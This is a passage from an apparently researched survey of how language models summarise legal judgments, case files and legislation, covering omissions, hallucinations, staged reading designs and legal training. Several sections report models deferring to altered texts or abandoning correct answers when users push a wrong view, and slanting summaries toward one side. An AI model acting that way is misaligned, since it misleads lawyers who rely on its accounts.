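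Some wrong answers were incomplete rather than false. *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991) overruled two decisions, *Booth v. Maryland* and *South Carolina v. Gathers*, but one response named only *Gathers*. A lawyer relying on that response might keep citing *Booth*. GPT-5 did much worse on older cases, identifying the overruled case in 82% of pairs from 1954 onwards but only 35% of those before 1882.

Most negative treatment is less explicit than an overruling. In *Validate Your Authority*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) tested whether models could tell how a later court had treated a precedent, given the paragraphs that discussed it. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, correctly sorted 79% of 239 examples into five broad categories. It recognised 21 of the 30 precedents that had lost their force altogether. The examples came from a study of the mistakes that commercial citators make. Lawyers use these services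 to check whether a case is still good law. The models in both studies date from 2025, so newer ones may well be better.

The same danger arises with legislation. *NitiBench+* (2026), a set of Thai legal questions scored against current law, found that models lost about three times as many points for missing a repeal as for missing an amendment. The strongest models improved the most when they received the text in force. But models also tend to rely on whatever text they receive. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) altered details such as effective dates and exceptions in European Union legislation, and found that models gave too much weight to the false versions, especially larger models. A model that receives an outdated judgment will therefore probably summarise it as if it were current. A summary should at least state the date of the decision and whether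 anyone has checked its later history.

### Whose side is the reader on?

A summary can also mislead without a false sentence or a missing condition. Suppose Harlow's lawyer reads that "Dunne owed £4,200, Harlow gave her written notice, and Judge Orr would have upheld it". Each statement is true, but the summary leaves out that Harlow lost.

*Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer, 2025) studied whether models select material in this way when told whose side the reader is on. OpenAI's o1 and Llama 3.3 70B each wrote four summaries of each of 200 Swiss Federal Supreme Court judgments, half criminal and half private law. For criminal cases, the four summaries were for a judge, a prosecutor, a defence lawyer and a reader with no stated role. For private law cases, lawyers for the plaintiff and the respondent replaced the prosecutor and defence lawyer.

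Two other models then graded the summaries. They used a list of the facts in each judgment, labelled as favourable, unfavourable or neutral to one side, and checked which facts each summary included. The favourability score is the share of favourable facts included minus the share of unfavourable facts included. If a summary contained 60% of the facts that helped the defence and 55% of those that hurt it, its score would be 0.05. The researchers scored the court's reasoning in the same way. The table gives the results for criminal cases, first with GPT-4o as the grader and then with a version of DeepSeek's R1. Positive scores favour the defence.

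| Summary written for | Facts | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Defence lawyer | 0.012 / 0.041 | −0.025 / −0.036 |
| Prosecutor | 0.001 / 0.019 | −0.093 / −0.105 |
| Judge | 0.026 / 0.030 | −0.071 / −0.097 |
| No stated role | 0.047 / 0.048 | −0.044 / −0.061 |
| Readers of a Swiss law blog (human-written) | 0.012 / 0.041 | −0.037 / −0.062 |

Cho and colleagues conclude that the models select content to suit the reader's role, but the evidence on facts is weak. On facts, the defence and prosecution summaries differed by only one or two percentage points, and the summaries with no stated role favoured the defence more than the defence summaries did. The defence summaries scored the same as those on the law blog, which the researchers chose as a neutral comparison. The reasoning differed more, by about seven points, and in the expected direction. In private law, the effects were smaller and the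 two graders often disagreed.

Three annotators with Swiss legal training read the summaries of ten cases and saw a much stronger lean. They judged all of o1's defence summaries favourable to the defence, but less than 20% of its prosecution summaries. Agreement among the annotators was moderate for criminal cases and only fair for private law.

The prompts probably explain why the readers' judgments differ from the scores. Besides identifying the reader, the defence prompt included instructions to summarise the arguments supporting the client, give the facts behind them, and refute likely counterarguments. The defence summaries by o1 averaged 670 words, about twice as long as those with no stated role, yet the lawyers' summaries generally included fewer of the facts. Much of the extra length was presumably argument, which readers would notice but a count of included facts would not measure.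 So the study mostly shows that models will argue a side when told to, but it doesn't show that merely mentioning the reader's job would have the same effect.

Arguing a side is also a large part of a lawyer's job, and a defence lawyer drafting a submission is expected to emphasise what helps the client. But the same lawyer needs to know the worst facts in the case when deciding whether to appeal, so a junior who left them out of an internal memo would be doing the job badly, even if every omission favoured the client. Selection is a fault when readers need a full account or believe they have one. A lawyer who wants help with an argument can ask for the strongest points on each side separately, which makes the selection visible.

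Cho and colleagues worry more about systems that infer a user's side from earlier conversations and adjust their summaries without saying so. Their experiment didn't test this, because the prompt stated every role. *TriBench-Ko* provides some related evidence from newer models. It tested whether they changed their answers when the user pushed an incorrect position, such as a lower court's view that the higher court had rejected. GPT-5.4 scored 0.83 out of 1 for keeping the right answer, but the average for 13 models was 0.65. If a lawyer tells a model what a case should say, the model may sometimes repeat that view even when it is wrong.

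### Is it worse to omit something or to invent it?

A reader who has only the summary can sometimes spot a hallucination. In the studies by Deroy and colleagues, one summary named the same firm as both buyer and seller, and another dated the judgment in a 1961 case to 2019. But the figure of £4.5 million would not make a reader suspicious, and most hallucinations that remain in fluent summaries are probably just as hard to spot.

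An omission usually leaves no clue, though occasionally a reader can spot one, for example when a summary mentions three grounds of appeal but discusses only two. In the Korean mortgage case, the small open model Qwen3.5-9B accepted a summary that correctly reported the contract as void. The summary left out why the Supreme Court had rejected the lower court's reasoning, the evidence about the party's mental capacity, and the point that the plaintiff's filing was still valid. Because the reported result was correct, a reader would have had no reason to look further.

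Models are also worse at detecting omissions than hallucinations. In *TriBench-Ko*, GPT-5.4 scored 0.93 on statements testing for hallucination but only 0.53 on those testing for omission, where random guessing would score roughly 0.5. The averages for all 13 models were 0.71 and 0.45. The benchmark measures whether models recognise flawed statements, not how often they write them. GAVEL's results on lawsuit histories suggest that models often write incomplete summaries, since most of those tested left out more than they added.

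The most dangerous error is probably a dropped condition, exception or deadline, because the sentence that remains is plausible and partly true, and a lawyer can act on it immediately. An invented case can also do great damage, but anyone who looks it up will find the problem. An outdated decision is nearly as hard to notice as a dropped condition, but lawyers already routinely use citators to check for it.

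Efforts to reduce hallucinations can make omissions worse. When Deroy and colleagues told ChatGPT to avoid hallucinations and inconsistencies in its summaries of the Indian judgments, the share of names that matched the source rose from 90% to 92%, and the share of numbers from 96% to 98%. But the average number of names in a summary fell from 16.5 to 13.9, and the summaries overlapped less with the expert's. ChatGPT has changed a great deal since then, but a law firm that asks a vendor only about hallucinations could still get a tool that leaves more out.

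## Do systems that read a case file in stages miss less?

Reading a case file in stages can recover facts that an ordinary summary leaves out, but the best evidence for this comes from systems that filled in checklists instead of writing summaries. The designs also fail in different ways, which are easiest to see by following one fact through each.

In an invented employment lawsuit, the case file is 300,000 tokens long and ends with a settlement agreement. The agreement's final pages require the employer to pay $2 million and allow the workers to reopen the case if it pays late. In a filing two years earlier, the employer had offered $1.5 million, which the workers refused.

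### Four ways to read the same file

In the one-pass design, a program joins the documents in date order, adds the instructions and gives everything to the model, which writes the summary directly. If the file fits in the context window, the input includes the $2 million. If it doesn't, the program has to cut something. Dou and colleagues, following earlier studies, removed text from the end of every document in their tests of summaries, which would delete the last pages of this agreement. Even with the full text, the model has to use two sentences from hundreds of pages when it writes about the outcome.

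A select-then-rewrite system first divides the file into pieces and picks the sentences in each that look most important, sometimes in several rounds, until the selection is short enough. A model then rewrites the selection as prose. The $2 million payment reaches the summary only if the selector picks it and the model keeps it. Because the model receives only the selected sentences, it can't restore anything the selector left out. If the selector kept the payment but dropped the condition about paying late, the reader would never learn of that condition.

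A chunk-by-chunk system reads the whole file in order and keeps a running checklist. In Dou and colleagues' version each chunk has 16,000 tokens, so this file would take 19 steps. At each step the model receives one chunk and the checklist so far, and it keeps the existing entries or adds new ones. When it reaches the agreement, it has only a few dozen pages to process, so it will probably find the $2 million. But if it earlier mistook the refused offer for a deal, the checklist already contains $1.5 million, and both figures may remain in the final checklist. Even a 1% chance of a false entry per chunk adds up to a 17% chance of at least one over 19 chunks.

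Some systems summarise each chunk separately and merge the results, instead of updating one summary chunk by chunk. *CourtPressGER* (2025), a project that generates press releases from German court decisions, uses merging for long decisions because updating preserves detail but can make the result incoherent.

GAVEL-AGENT, designed by Dou and colleagues, lets a model choose what to read and gives it six tools. One lists the documents, one reads up to 10,000 tokens of a document, and one searches for a pattern of words. The other three look up, add to and correct the checklist. The agent would probably find the agreement in the list, open it, and record the $2 million with the exact words, the document and the location. It could also correct an entry about the refused offer. But it might stop too soon. If the agreement appears in the court's index as "Exhibit C", the agent may never open it,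 and a search for "settlement" will find nothing if the only term used in the document is "compromise".

The agent can also lose text it has already read. After every action, the program rebuilds the model's input with a record of up to 100 past actions, but only the latest five include the text that the model read. If the agent reads the condition about late payment and doesn't write it down, the condition is gone from its input a few actions later.

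### How the designs compared in GAVEL

Dou and colleagues compared three of these designs, all but select-then-rewrite, on 40 lawsuits. Each system filled in the 26-item checklist from the court documents, and the researchers scored the results against checklists that students had extracted from the experts' histories. The 40 checklists had 1,040 entries in total. The experts' histories contained information for 651 of them and nothing for the other 389. The table shows the best version of each design.

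| Design | Model | Checklist score | Left blank, out of 651 | Filled in where the expert had nothing, out of 389 | Tokens per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | GPT-4.1 | 46.9 | 49 | 107 | about 4.4 million |
| 26 agents, one per item | Qwen3 30B-A3B | 43.5 | 39 | 102 | 2.8 million |
| Chunk by chunk | Qwen3 30B-A3B | 38.8 | 15 | 188 | about 6.8 million |

Dou and colleagues report the agents' total, which was 36% lower than for one pass and 59% lower than for chunk-by-chunk reading. The other two totals can be calculated from these figures. The paper's counts of tool calls imply that the totals are averages per case.

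Reading the case file chunk by chunk left the fewest entries blank but scored lowest, because the system recorded too much and kept its early mistakes. For example, it named a court-appointed monitor in only two cases but filled in the entry for monitors' findings in 31.

Some of the extra entries were probably correct, however, even though the score penalises them. All three designs stated the type of lawyer in nine cases where the expert's history did not. That information exists in every lawsuit, because every party either has a lawyer or appears without one. In the Idaho abortion case, an agent recorded that each side would pay its own legal fees. The comparison labels this a hallucination because the expert's history contains no settlement terms, but the clause probably came from the parties' agreement to dismiss the case. In the same case, the agent responsible for how long court orders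 lasted made the more serious mistake of recording nothing, although the expert's history gave dates for several suspensions of the injunction.

### How much did reading in chunks recover?

The most impressive figure for staged reading comes from a separate comparison with ordinary summaries. Average recall was about 75 for chunk-by-chunk checklists and about 47 for summaries by the five best commercial models, a difference of 28.2 points and a relative gain of 60%. The gain was 13.9 points for basic case information, 36.6 for settlements and 45.9 for related cases.

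Part of that gain may reflect the checklist's lack of a word limit, and the results for settlement terms suggest that this part could be large. The experts' histories included such terms in 12 of the 40 cases. Chunk-by-chunk reading and GPT-4.1 in one pass each left the entry blank in five of those 12 cases, and the agents left it blank in seven. The entries that were filled in were not always correct. On a scale from 0 to 1, the entries for settlement terms scored 0.25 for one pass, 0.18 for the agents and 0.11 for chunk-by-chunk reading.

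Still, GPT-4.1 is a large commercial model and Qwen3 30B-A3B is a small open one. Chunk-by-chunk reading with the weaker model left only 15 entries blank in total, against GPT-4.1's 49. Checking every page for the answer to one question does seem to catch more, but keeping false entries out is difficult.

### What did the agents miss?

Dou and colleagues report that the agents had higher precision but lower recall than the other designs. The agents left fewer entries blank than GPT-4.1 did, but a filled entry can still be incomplete because most items can have several values. For example, an agent that finds only one of five court rulings fills in the entry but misses the other four.

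The agents read little of each case file. The 1,040 agents (26 for each of 40 cases) made 504 searches and 2,551 reads, or about two and a half reads each. That covers at most 25,000 tokens per agent, from files that averaged roughly 170,000. Such an agent will find a filing date easily but has little chance of finding every ruling in a long case. By contrast, agents built on another small model, GPT-oss 20B, made about 28 searches and eight reads each.

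Splitting the work among 26 agents helped. A single Qwen agent filling in all 26 checklist items produced poor results and made about ten reads per case, compared with 64 for the 26 agents together. Dou and colleagues suggest that the full checklist is too long a task for one agent of this kind.

When the researchers compared agents with a single pass, they changed both the design and the model. The agents came within 3.4 points of GPT-4.1 with a much smaller model, Qwen, which is encouraging, but the researchers did not run GPT-4.1 as an agent or Qwen in a single pass. Only the agents and the chunk-by-chunk system used the same model, and the agents scored 4.7 points higher with less than half the tokens. On ten medical reviews, where the researchers changed only the checklist, the agents scored highest and used at least 77% fewer tokens than the other designs.

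The agents' token saving over one pass is less impressive than it looks, because Dou and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 about each checklist item separately and so sent it the whole file 26 times. Asking about all 26 items in a single call would have taken roughly 170,000 tokens per case, far fewer than the agents used. They asked separately because it gave more accurate answers, but a law firm that only wants a rough overview could reasonably choose the single call.

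### Does it help to select the passages first?

The evidence for select-then-rewrite is weaker, and much of it comes from models with very small context windows. *Summarizing Long Regulatory Documents with a Multi-Step Pipeline* (Sie, Beek and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on 179 European Union legal documents, using six models to write the summaries. Selecting sentences first raised ROUGE-1 from 45.9 to 48.7 for BART, which had a 1,024-token window, and from 40.9 to 44.7 for Llama 3, which had a window of about 8,000 tokens. But it lowered the score from 36.7 to 30.5 for PegasusX, which had a window of about 16,000 tokens.

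The results only partly support the simple explanation that selection helps when a document doesn't fit in the model's window and hurts when it does. T5 and Pegasus, two other models with very short windows, also scored slightly lower on ROUGE-1 with selection. Sie and colleagues suggest that extracted sentences are less coherent than the original document, and so harder for some models to process. Repeated selection was generally worse than a single round, as one would expect if each round discards something useful.

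Two experts from a partner company also rated six summaries of the EU's carbon border levy regulation, which they already knew well. The combination with the highest ROUGE scores got 2.0 out of 5 for factual correctness. BART without selection got 3.5 on that measure but 1.0 for usability. The experts preferred a combination whose selector had been trained on legal text, although one noted that its summary was incomplete. Two readers and one document can't establish which design is best, but the ratings show that automatic scores are a poor guide to whether a summary is usable.

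A newer study has a stronger design on paper but no expert readers. Deroy, Ghosh and Ghosh (2026), in *A Tree-of-Thoughts Inspired Hybrid Approach for Legal Case Judgement Summarization using LLMs*, used three prompts in sequence on 50 Indian judgments:

1. Copy the most important sentences on the facts, the issues, the holding and the court's reasoning.
2. Rate each of the four groups from 1 to 5 for completeness and for faithful copying.
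3. Write a summary using only the selected sentences.

With DeepSeek-R1, this raised ROUGE-L to 28.5, from 26.2 when the model wrote the summary directly. ROUGE-2 rose from 24.9 to 30.6, but copying sentences alone scored 29.5. BERTScore was almost unchanged, at 59.6 compared with 59.8. With Llama 3.2, the gains were about one point or less on each measure.

As printed, the second prompt gives the model the selected sentences but not the judgment, so the model cannot identify what the selection left out. The printed prompts also don't tell the model to select again after a low rating. They follow a single path, whereas tree-of-thoughts methods usually explore several alternatives and keep the most promising.

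*Combining Extractive and Generative Methods for Legal Summarization* (2025), a competition entry on Indian judgments, found an even smaller gain from rewriting. The selection program alone had an average score of 20.04. After Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the selected sentences, the average of the entry's three overlap scores was about 20.2. The rewritten text may well have been easier to read, but overlap scores hardly measure readability. Apart from the two experts' ratings of one regulation, the evidence for selecting first therefore consists of automatic comparisons of wording and similarity. None of these studies counted how many necessary facts the selection step left out.

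### Can a model write the summary from its notes?

GAVEL's systems filled in the checklist but did not write summaries. Dou and colleagues suggest that a model could write a summary from the completed checklist, but leave this to future work. The model would have to choose among hundreds of entries, put them in order and explain how they are connected, and it could still omit the $2 million even if the checklist contained it.

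Some developers have built systems that take this step for other kinds of legal document. *CoPERLex* (2025) selects content from a judgment, plans the summary as a series of events, and then writes it. The most relevant example from 2026 comes from Romania, where a court decision has to include a summary of the case file. *Leveraging Language Models for Document Summarization in the Romanian Judicial System* (Bădoiu, Gutu-Robu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that extracts five things from each side's main filing: the parties, the claims, the legal grounds, the arguments and the evidence. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, processes each one separately, and an ordinary program assembles the summary.

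Bădoiu and colleagues report over 90% semantic similarity with human-written summaries and call the performance human-level. Like BERTScore, semantic similarity is a poor measure of omissions. The task is also easier than writing the history of a lawsuit, because files averaged only about 60,000 tokens and a user first marks which documents are relevant, so the system doesn't have to find an important fact in an unexpected place.

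Fixed headings can improve the scores too. *De la génération libre à la génération contrôlée* (Baccari, 2026) tested Mistral 7B on 100 US Supreme Court cases. The model summarised each case in chunks and then merged the results. One version required separate fields for the facts, the legal question and the conclusion, and a program made the model try again if its answer didn't fit. ROUGE-1 rose from 34.5 with ordinary prompting to 43.8, while BERTScore rose only from 85.2 to 85.8. Another version used the draft to find five related passages in the same case and then revised the summary, but its ROUGE-1 was 33.8, slightly lower than the draft's.

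The input in this study included the Court's official syllabus, a good summary that a system working on a new lawsuit would not have. Baccari also acknowledges that a model can satisfy the required format and still oversimplify the court's reasoning. The program can detect a missing conclusion but can't check whether a conclusion is correct.

Two other results suggest that a system should not rely on its notes alone. In *Parthenon Law* (2026), the pass rate of legal agents built on GPT-5.4-mini fell as the source documents got longer. Giving the agents a stored summary of every document made almost no difference on average and was slightly harmful on short matters. The worst losses were on tasks such as extracting and comparing facts, where the model used the summary in place of the source rather than to find the right page. Stricter procedures for retrieving and verifying the original text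 did help.

*Fidelity Before Structure* (2026) found something similar, though in long conversations rather than legal documents. Models answered questions better from the original passages than from organised notes, even when the notes included exact quotations. Such notes still omit any text the model didn't select. In the employment case, an entry might quote the promise to pay $2 million exactly but omit the next sentence, which covers what happens if the employer pays late.

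### Will larger context windows make stages unnecessary?

Larger context windows remove one reason for working in stages, that the file is too long to fit. According to *SCOUT* (2026), leading commercial models now offer windows of up to a million tokens and almost always find a single fact planted in a long text. They still have trouble combining evidence from different parts of a document. Writing a lawsuit's history requires this, as the repeatedly suspended order in the Idaho case shows.

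*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested six leading models as agents answering questions, and all six were less accurate when the evidence was buried in other material than when it was in clear view. GPT-5.6 fell from 82.9% to 78.9%, Claude Fable 5 from 89.4% to 77.9%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 85.2% to 67.5%. The test did not cover legal summaries, and newer versions of some of these models are already in use. Still, the losses suggest that letting an agent search for itself does not solve the problem of buried evidence.

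Splitting up an input can help even when all of it would fit in the model's context window. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), a model divides a long input and calls itself on the parts. This method performed up to twice as well as ordinary models and other common methods, at a similar or lower average cost. It also improved results on inputs that fit in the window, for tasks where the amount of work grows with the length of the input. Writing the history of a lawsuit is probably such a task, since each additional filing may change the story.

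The gains from selecting passages first seem the most likely to disappear as models improve, because they were clearest in models that could process only a small part of the document. Stronger models should also make fewer of the mistakes that built up in the chunk-by-chunk checklists, such as confusing an offer with a settlement. One capable agent may handle all 26 items. Dou and colleagues did not test their agents with the strongest commercial models because of the cost, so nobody knows whether the agents would still do better than chunk-by-chunk reading with those models.

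Asking a separate question about each important item will probably stay useful for longer. A general request for a summary lets the model omit the settlement, while a direct question about settlement terms makes it look for them. Being able to reopen the source should also remain useful, because better notes still leave things out. The cost of the extra reading will matter less as models get cheaper, and processing 6.8 million tokens may already be worthwhile for a case in which one missed term could cost $2 million.

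For a case like that, the most promising design is probably one in which a model reads every chunk to collect possible entries, reopens the quoted passages to remove mistakes and recover conditions, and only then writes the summary. None of these studies compared that combination with a single pass by the same model on whole case files, with both summaries held to the same length.

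## Does training on legal text or marking a document's structure help?

Training on legal text has made small models better at summarising judgments in several tests. The evidence that these models beat large general-purpose ones is weaker, because it comes mostly from word-overlap scores or from comparisons with old or cheap general models.

### Three ways to add legal knowledge

Continued pre-training takes a model that already handles ordinary language and trains it further on judgments and statutes, without any summaries. The model is trained to predict the next word or restore blanked-out words. Developers hope this will fill gaps in its vocabulary and background knowledge, such as which courts a country has.

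Fine-tuning trains a model on pairs of documents and expert summaries, making the expert's wording more probable when the model receives the matching document. The model should therefore learn what experts include, how much they write and which format they use. Fine-tuning mainly addresses poor selection of content.

Role labelling changes the document instead of the model. Before the model summarises a judgment, a person or a program labels each passage as a fact, an argument, an issue, a reason or a conclusion. In the invented tenancy case, a label could mark the claim that Dunne abandoned the flat as Harlow's argument rather than a fact. Labels can also show which few sentences in a long judgment belong in a summary.

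### Indian judgments in English and Hindi

Datta, Goswami and colleagues (2026), in *Advantages of Domain Knowledge Injection for Legal Document Summarization*, tested continued pre-training using 3,122 Indian judgments that legal practitioners had summarised in English and Hindi. They used three small models with between 770 million and 2 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They fine-tuned one copy of each model directly on the summaries. Before fine-tuning the second copy, they trained it on roughly 30,000 Indian legal documents, which took 18 to 20 hours on a single graphics card.

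| Model | Summaries | ROUGE-2, fine-tuning only | ROUGE-2, legal pre-training first | Names that also appear in the judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large | English | 30.5 | 32.7 | 65% → 84% |
| Gemma 2 2B | English | 28.2 | 32.0 | 47% → 48% |
| mT5-large | Hindi | 22.8 | 26.7 | not measured |

The paper's headline gains of 20% to 23% in ROUGE-2 are relative to the best earlier systems. Compared with fine-tuning alone, legal pre-training added 7% for T5, 13% for Gemma and 17% for mT5. T5 scored about the same after training on 68,000 documents as on 27,000.

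Some serious errors disappeared with legal pre-training. Without it, T5 referred to a "Supreme Court of Bombay", which does not exist, and mT5 attributed to the Supreme Court a statement that was not in the judgment.

Datta and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 50 of the judgments, using a short prompt. It scored only 21.2 on ROUGE-2 in English and 7.1 in Hindi, and they conclude that it struggles with specialised legal work. That conclusion is too strong for English, because the reference summaries quote the judgments at length and copying therefore raises ROUGE scores. The highest English score (38.6) went to a program that only copies sentences, whereas the prompt did not ask GPT-4 to quote. Of the names in GPT-4's summaries, 76% appeared in the judgment, a smaller share than for the legally trained T5 but a much larger one than for the legally trained Gemma.

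### What can one expert and ten judgments show?

A law graduate with two years' professional experience then rated 40 summaries of ten judgments, without knowing which model had written each one. Each judgment had two English summaries by Gemma and two Hindi summaries by mT5, and in each pair one came from the model with legal pre-training and the other from the model without it.

In English, legal pre-training raised the average score for preserving important information from 3.0 to 4.5 out of 5, and the score for covering the parties' arguments from 2.0 to 3.5. Factual consistency rose from 3.5 to 4.0. In Hindi, fluency rose from 2.5 to 3.7 and coverage of the facts from 2.8 to 4.0, but the score for important information stayed at 4.0 and the score for arguments fell slightly.

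Ten judgments are enough to detect a large and consistent difference. If the expert had preferred one version on all ten, luck would be an unlikely explanation, but luck alone would produce a split at least as favourable as seven to three about one time in six. The paper gives only averages, so readers can't tell how consistent the expert's preference was. The gain of 1.5 points for important information is probably real for this expert. The gain of 0.5 for factual consistency is only five points in total across ten summaries, and could come entirely from two or three of them.

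The review had only one reviewer, a limitation that ten more judgments would not fix. *JUDGMENTBENCH* found that lawyers often disagree about which of two answers is better, and a second expert might have cared less about the arguments or more about length. The review supports the claim that legal pre-training improves a small model, but because it left out GPT-4, it can't show whether the improved model is better than a large one.

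### Marking issues, reasons and conclusions

Research on role labels predates current models. In *ArgLegalSumm*, Elaraby and Litman (2022) used 1,049 Canadian cases in which annotators had marked the sentences giving issues, reasons and conclusions. They trained a classifier to find these sentences, tagged them, and fine-tuned a small model, Longformer, on the tagged text. ROUGE-2 rose from 22.8 to 26.3.

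The classifier's F1 was only 63%, yet its tags worked as well as the human ones. A single tag for all three roles did about as well on ROUGE-2 as separate tags. This suggests that the tags helped by marking important sentences, and that distinguishing reasons from conclusions mattered little. The scheme has no separate label for a party's submissions, so it does not directly address the error of reporting a party's argument as the court's finding. *Towards Argument-Aware Abstractive Summarization of Long Legal Opinions with Summary Reranking* (Elaraby, Zhong and Litman, 2023) combined similar tags with a step that ranks several candidate summaries.

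The labels have since become more useful for measuring summaries than for producing them. *ARC* (Elaraby and Litman, 2025) uses them to measure how much of a judgment's important argument survives in a summary. A language model splits each passage labelled as an issue, reason or conclusion into separate facts, and an LLM judge marks each fact as covered, missing or misstated. The score is the share of facts covered in each passage, averaged across passages. For example, if three passages contain four, two and one facts, and the summary covers two, two and none of them, the score is (0.5 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.5.

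Issues, reasons and conclusions made up only about 8% of the text of the Canadian judgments but 67% of the expert summaries. The best of eight small open models, Qwen2.5 7B, scored 0.73. It left out 28% of the facts and misstated 3%, so omission was again the larger problem. The models covered conclusions better than issues or reasons, and they did worse when the important passages came later in the judgment.

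The expert summaries scored 0.98, but this is not a fair human benchmark because the list of important arguments comes from those same summaries. The score mainly confirms that the measure works. A second lawyer summarising the same cases would almost certainly score lower.

### Can a prompt do the same job?

Telling a model to focus on the "key arguments" did little in the ARC tests. It raised Qwen2.5 7B's score from 0.68 to 0.70 on a sample of 100 cases and lowered the scores of two Llama models.

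Asking for each part of a summary separately seems to work better than asking for the whole summary at once. *Nyay-Darpan* (Bhattacharyya, Kashid and colleagues, 2025) summarised Indian consumer case files with Llama 3.1 8B, without training it. One version used a single prompt. Another used a separate prompt for each of six parts, including the issues, each side's evidence and the remedies sought, and told the model to reason step by step. With separate prompts, human ratings for the accuracy of the overview rose from 3.1 to 4.3 out of 5, and the share of summaries with accurate evidence rose from 16% to 67%. The researchers also rewrote the instructions, so some of the gain may come from clearer wording. Changing the prompts cost far less than training a model.

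Larger models may also need less help to recognise the parts of a judgment. Xuan and colleagues found that fine-tuning improved the labelling of passages in Hong Kong judgments, but the improvement shrank as the models got bigger. A current model can probably label passages from instructions alone, as in the three-step prompts that Deroy and colleagues used.

### Learning from a larger model

*Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (Elaraby, Elhady and Litman, 2026) trained small models without role labels. It had larger models summarise 1,000 Canadian judgments and trained the small models to imitate those summaries, a method called distillation. It then tested the small models on the 1,049 labelled cases with the ARC score.

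| Model | ARC score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, plain prompt | 0.66 |
| Qwen3 8B, planning the arguments first | 0.70 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained on expert summaries | 0.53 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained on GPT-5-mini's summaries | 0.74 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained on Qwen3 14B's summaries | 0.78 |
| GPT-5-mini, plain prompt | 0.74 |
| Qwen3 14B, plain prompt | 0.74 |

Training on Qwen3 14B's summaries cut the share of missing facts from 30% to 17% and the share of misstated facts from 12% to 9%. Most of the drop in missing facts came from the first ten or so examples.

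Training on the experts' summaries of the same 1,000 judgments made the 8B model worse, although it helped the smallest model in the study. Some of the resulting summaries were fluent and of normal length but described the procedure or one party's allegations without reporting the decision. The researchers think this is partly because the experts' wording was much further from what the small models would naturally write, so 1,000 examples were too few to learn from. If this holds elsewhere, a law firm's archive of old summaries may be less useful for training than it looks.

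Oddly, the 8B model scored higher than the model it imitated. The ARC score does not penalise unimportant material, so part of the gain could come from including more facts of every kind. No lawyer compared the two sets of summaries.

### Do specialised models beat large general ones?

Whether training on legal text helps often depends on the measure. In *Unlocking Legal Knowledge*, Rolshoven, Rasiah and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several small models on headnotes from the Swiss Federal Supreme Court in German, French and Italian. The best of them, Qwen2.5 14B, scored 20.0 on ROUGE-2, slightly ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (19.2) and GPT-4o (18.9), which were both given one example in the prompt. An LLM judge also compared the models' headnotes with the official ones for accuracy, completeness, clarity and legal references. On that measure, Claude scored 41 out of 100, GPT-4o 40 and the fine-tuned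 model 31. Fine-tuning apparently improved the small model's imitation of the style of Swiss headnotes more than its choice of legal points.

The results in *CourtPressGER* are even less encouraging. The paper fine-tuned Teuken 7B, a small open model, first on summaries of sections of German judgments and then on the courts' own press releases. An LLM judge gave the newer version of Teuken 4.2 out of 10 both before and after this training. The older version scored 3.1 both times, even though its ROUGE-1 rose from 16 to 29. GPT-4o scored 8.0 and the open model Llama 3.3 70B scored 7.7.

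Three annotators, one of them a licensed attorney, also ranked the texts for 14 cases. They put the courts' own releases first, GPT-4o's and Llama's next, and Teuken's near the bottom. But Teuken was a poor starting point. Mistral 7B, about the same size, scored 6.3 without any legal training when it read the whole judgment. Fine-tuning may not make up for a weak model's shortcomings, but a stronger small model might have gained more.

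Legal training also transfers badly between countries. *Low-Resource Court Judgment Summarization for Common Law Systems* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2023) introduced CLSum, a collection of judgments from Canada, Hong Kong, the United Kingdom and Australia, with only 192 from Canada and 233 from Hong Kong. On the Canadian judgments, a small model already fine-tuned on US securities litigation scored 7.0 on ROUGE-2, compared with 18.6 for GPT-3.5. Fine-tuning on Canadian summaries raised the small model's score to 20.3, but a general model from the same family reached 19.6 with the same local training, so the American legal training had added very little.

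A larger model can help create training examples when local ones are scarce. CLSum used one to rephrase the training texts while keeping the legal terms accurate, which doubled the number of examples. ROUGE-2 rose by an average of 4.8% for Canada but only 0.1% for Australia, which already had about 1,000 judgments.

### Is a small legal model still worth having?

No published study appears to have compared a small legal model with a leading general-purpose model from late 2026. In the nearest comparison, the trained Qwen3 8B scored 0.78 and GPT-5-mini scored 0.74. That is impressive for an 8-billion-parameter model, but GPT-5-mini is an older and cheaper model, and its prompt contained little beyond an instruction to summarise the text in a given number of words. Planning the arguments first raised the untrained 8B model's score by 0.04, the same as the gap between the trained model and GPT-5-mini.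 Planning helped larger models less, so GPT-5-mini might not gain as much.

So for an ordinary English-language judgment, a lawyer who has a current general-purpose model probably gains nothing from a small legal one. The lawyer's time would be better spent writing a prompt with separate requests for the issue, the holding, the reasons and each side's arguments.

Confidentiality is a better reason to consider a small model, since some clients will not allow their files to leave the firm's computers. But a general open model can also run locally, and Llama 3.3 70B came close to GPT-4o on the German press releases. Training matters most when the firm's hardware can run only a small model. Distillation suits this situation well, because the training examples can come from public judgments and no client document has to go to an outside company.

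Computing costs may matter to a court that wants to summarise its whole archive. In the Indian study, Gemma took about 30 hours to train and then about two minutes to summarise each judgment, all on one graphics card. For a single important case, the saving is trivial compared with the cost of a lawyer's time or the harm from a missed condition.

The case for specialised training may be strongest in languages with little legal text, though the evidence is old. GPT-4's very low score in Hindi may not reflect how well current models perform, and no expert rated its Hindi summaries. mT5 did as well after training on a mixture of English and Hindi legal documents (26.7) as on Hindi alone (26.4), so a court with few documents in its own language could add English ones to its training set. It should first have local lawyers check a current general-purpose model's summaries of a few dozen of its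 own judgments, because the training may be unnecessary.

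## Can a summary be checked without rereading the whole source?

A lawyer can check a statement in a summary by finding the passage behind it, but an omission leaves nothing to look up. Suppose a summary of the invented employment lawsuit gives the settlement as $1.5 million. A lawyer who doubts the figure can open the settlement agreement, find $2 million and correct the summary in a few minutes. Now suppose the summary gives the right figure but omits the workers' right to reopen the case if the employer pays late. The lawyer could confirm every statement in the summary and still miss that condition, because finding it requires reading more of the agreement than those checks do.

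### Linking each sentence to its source

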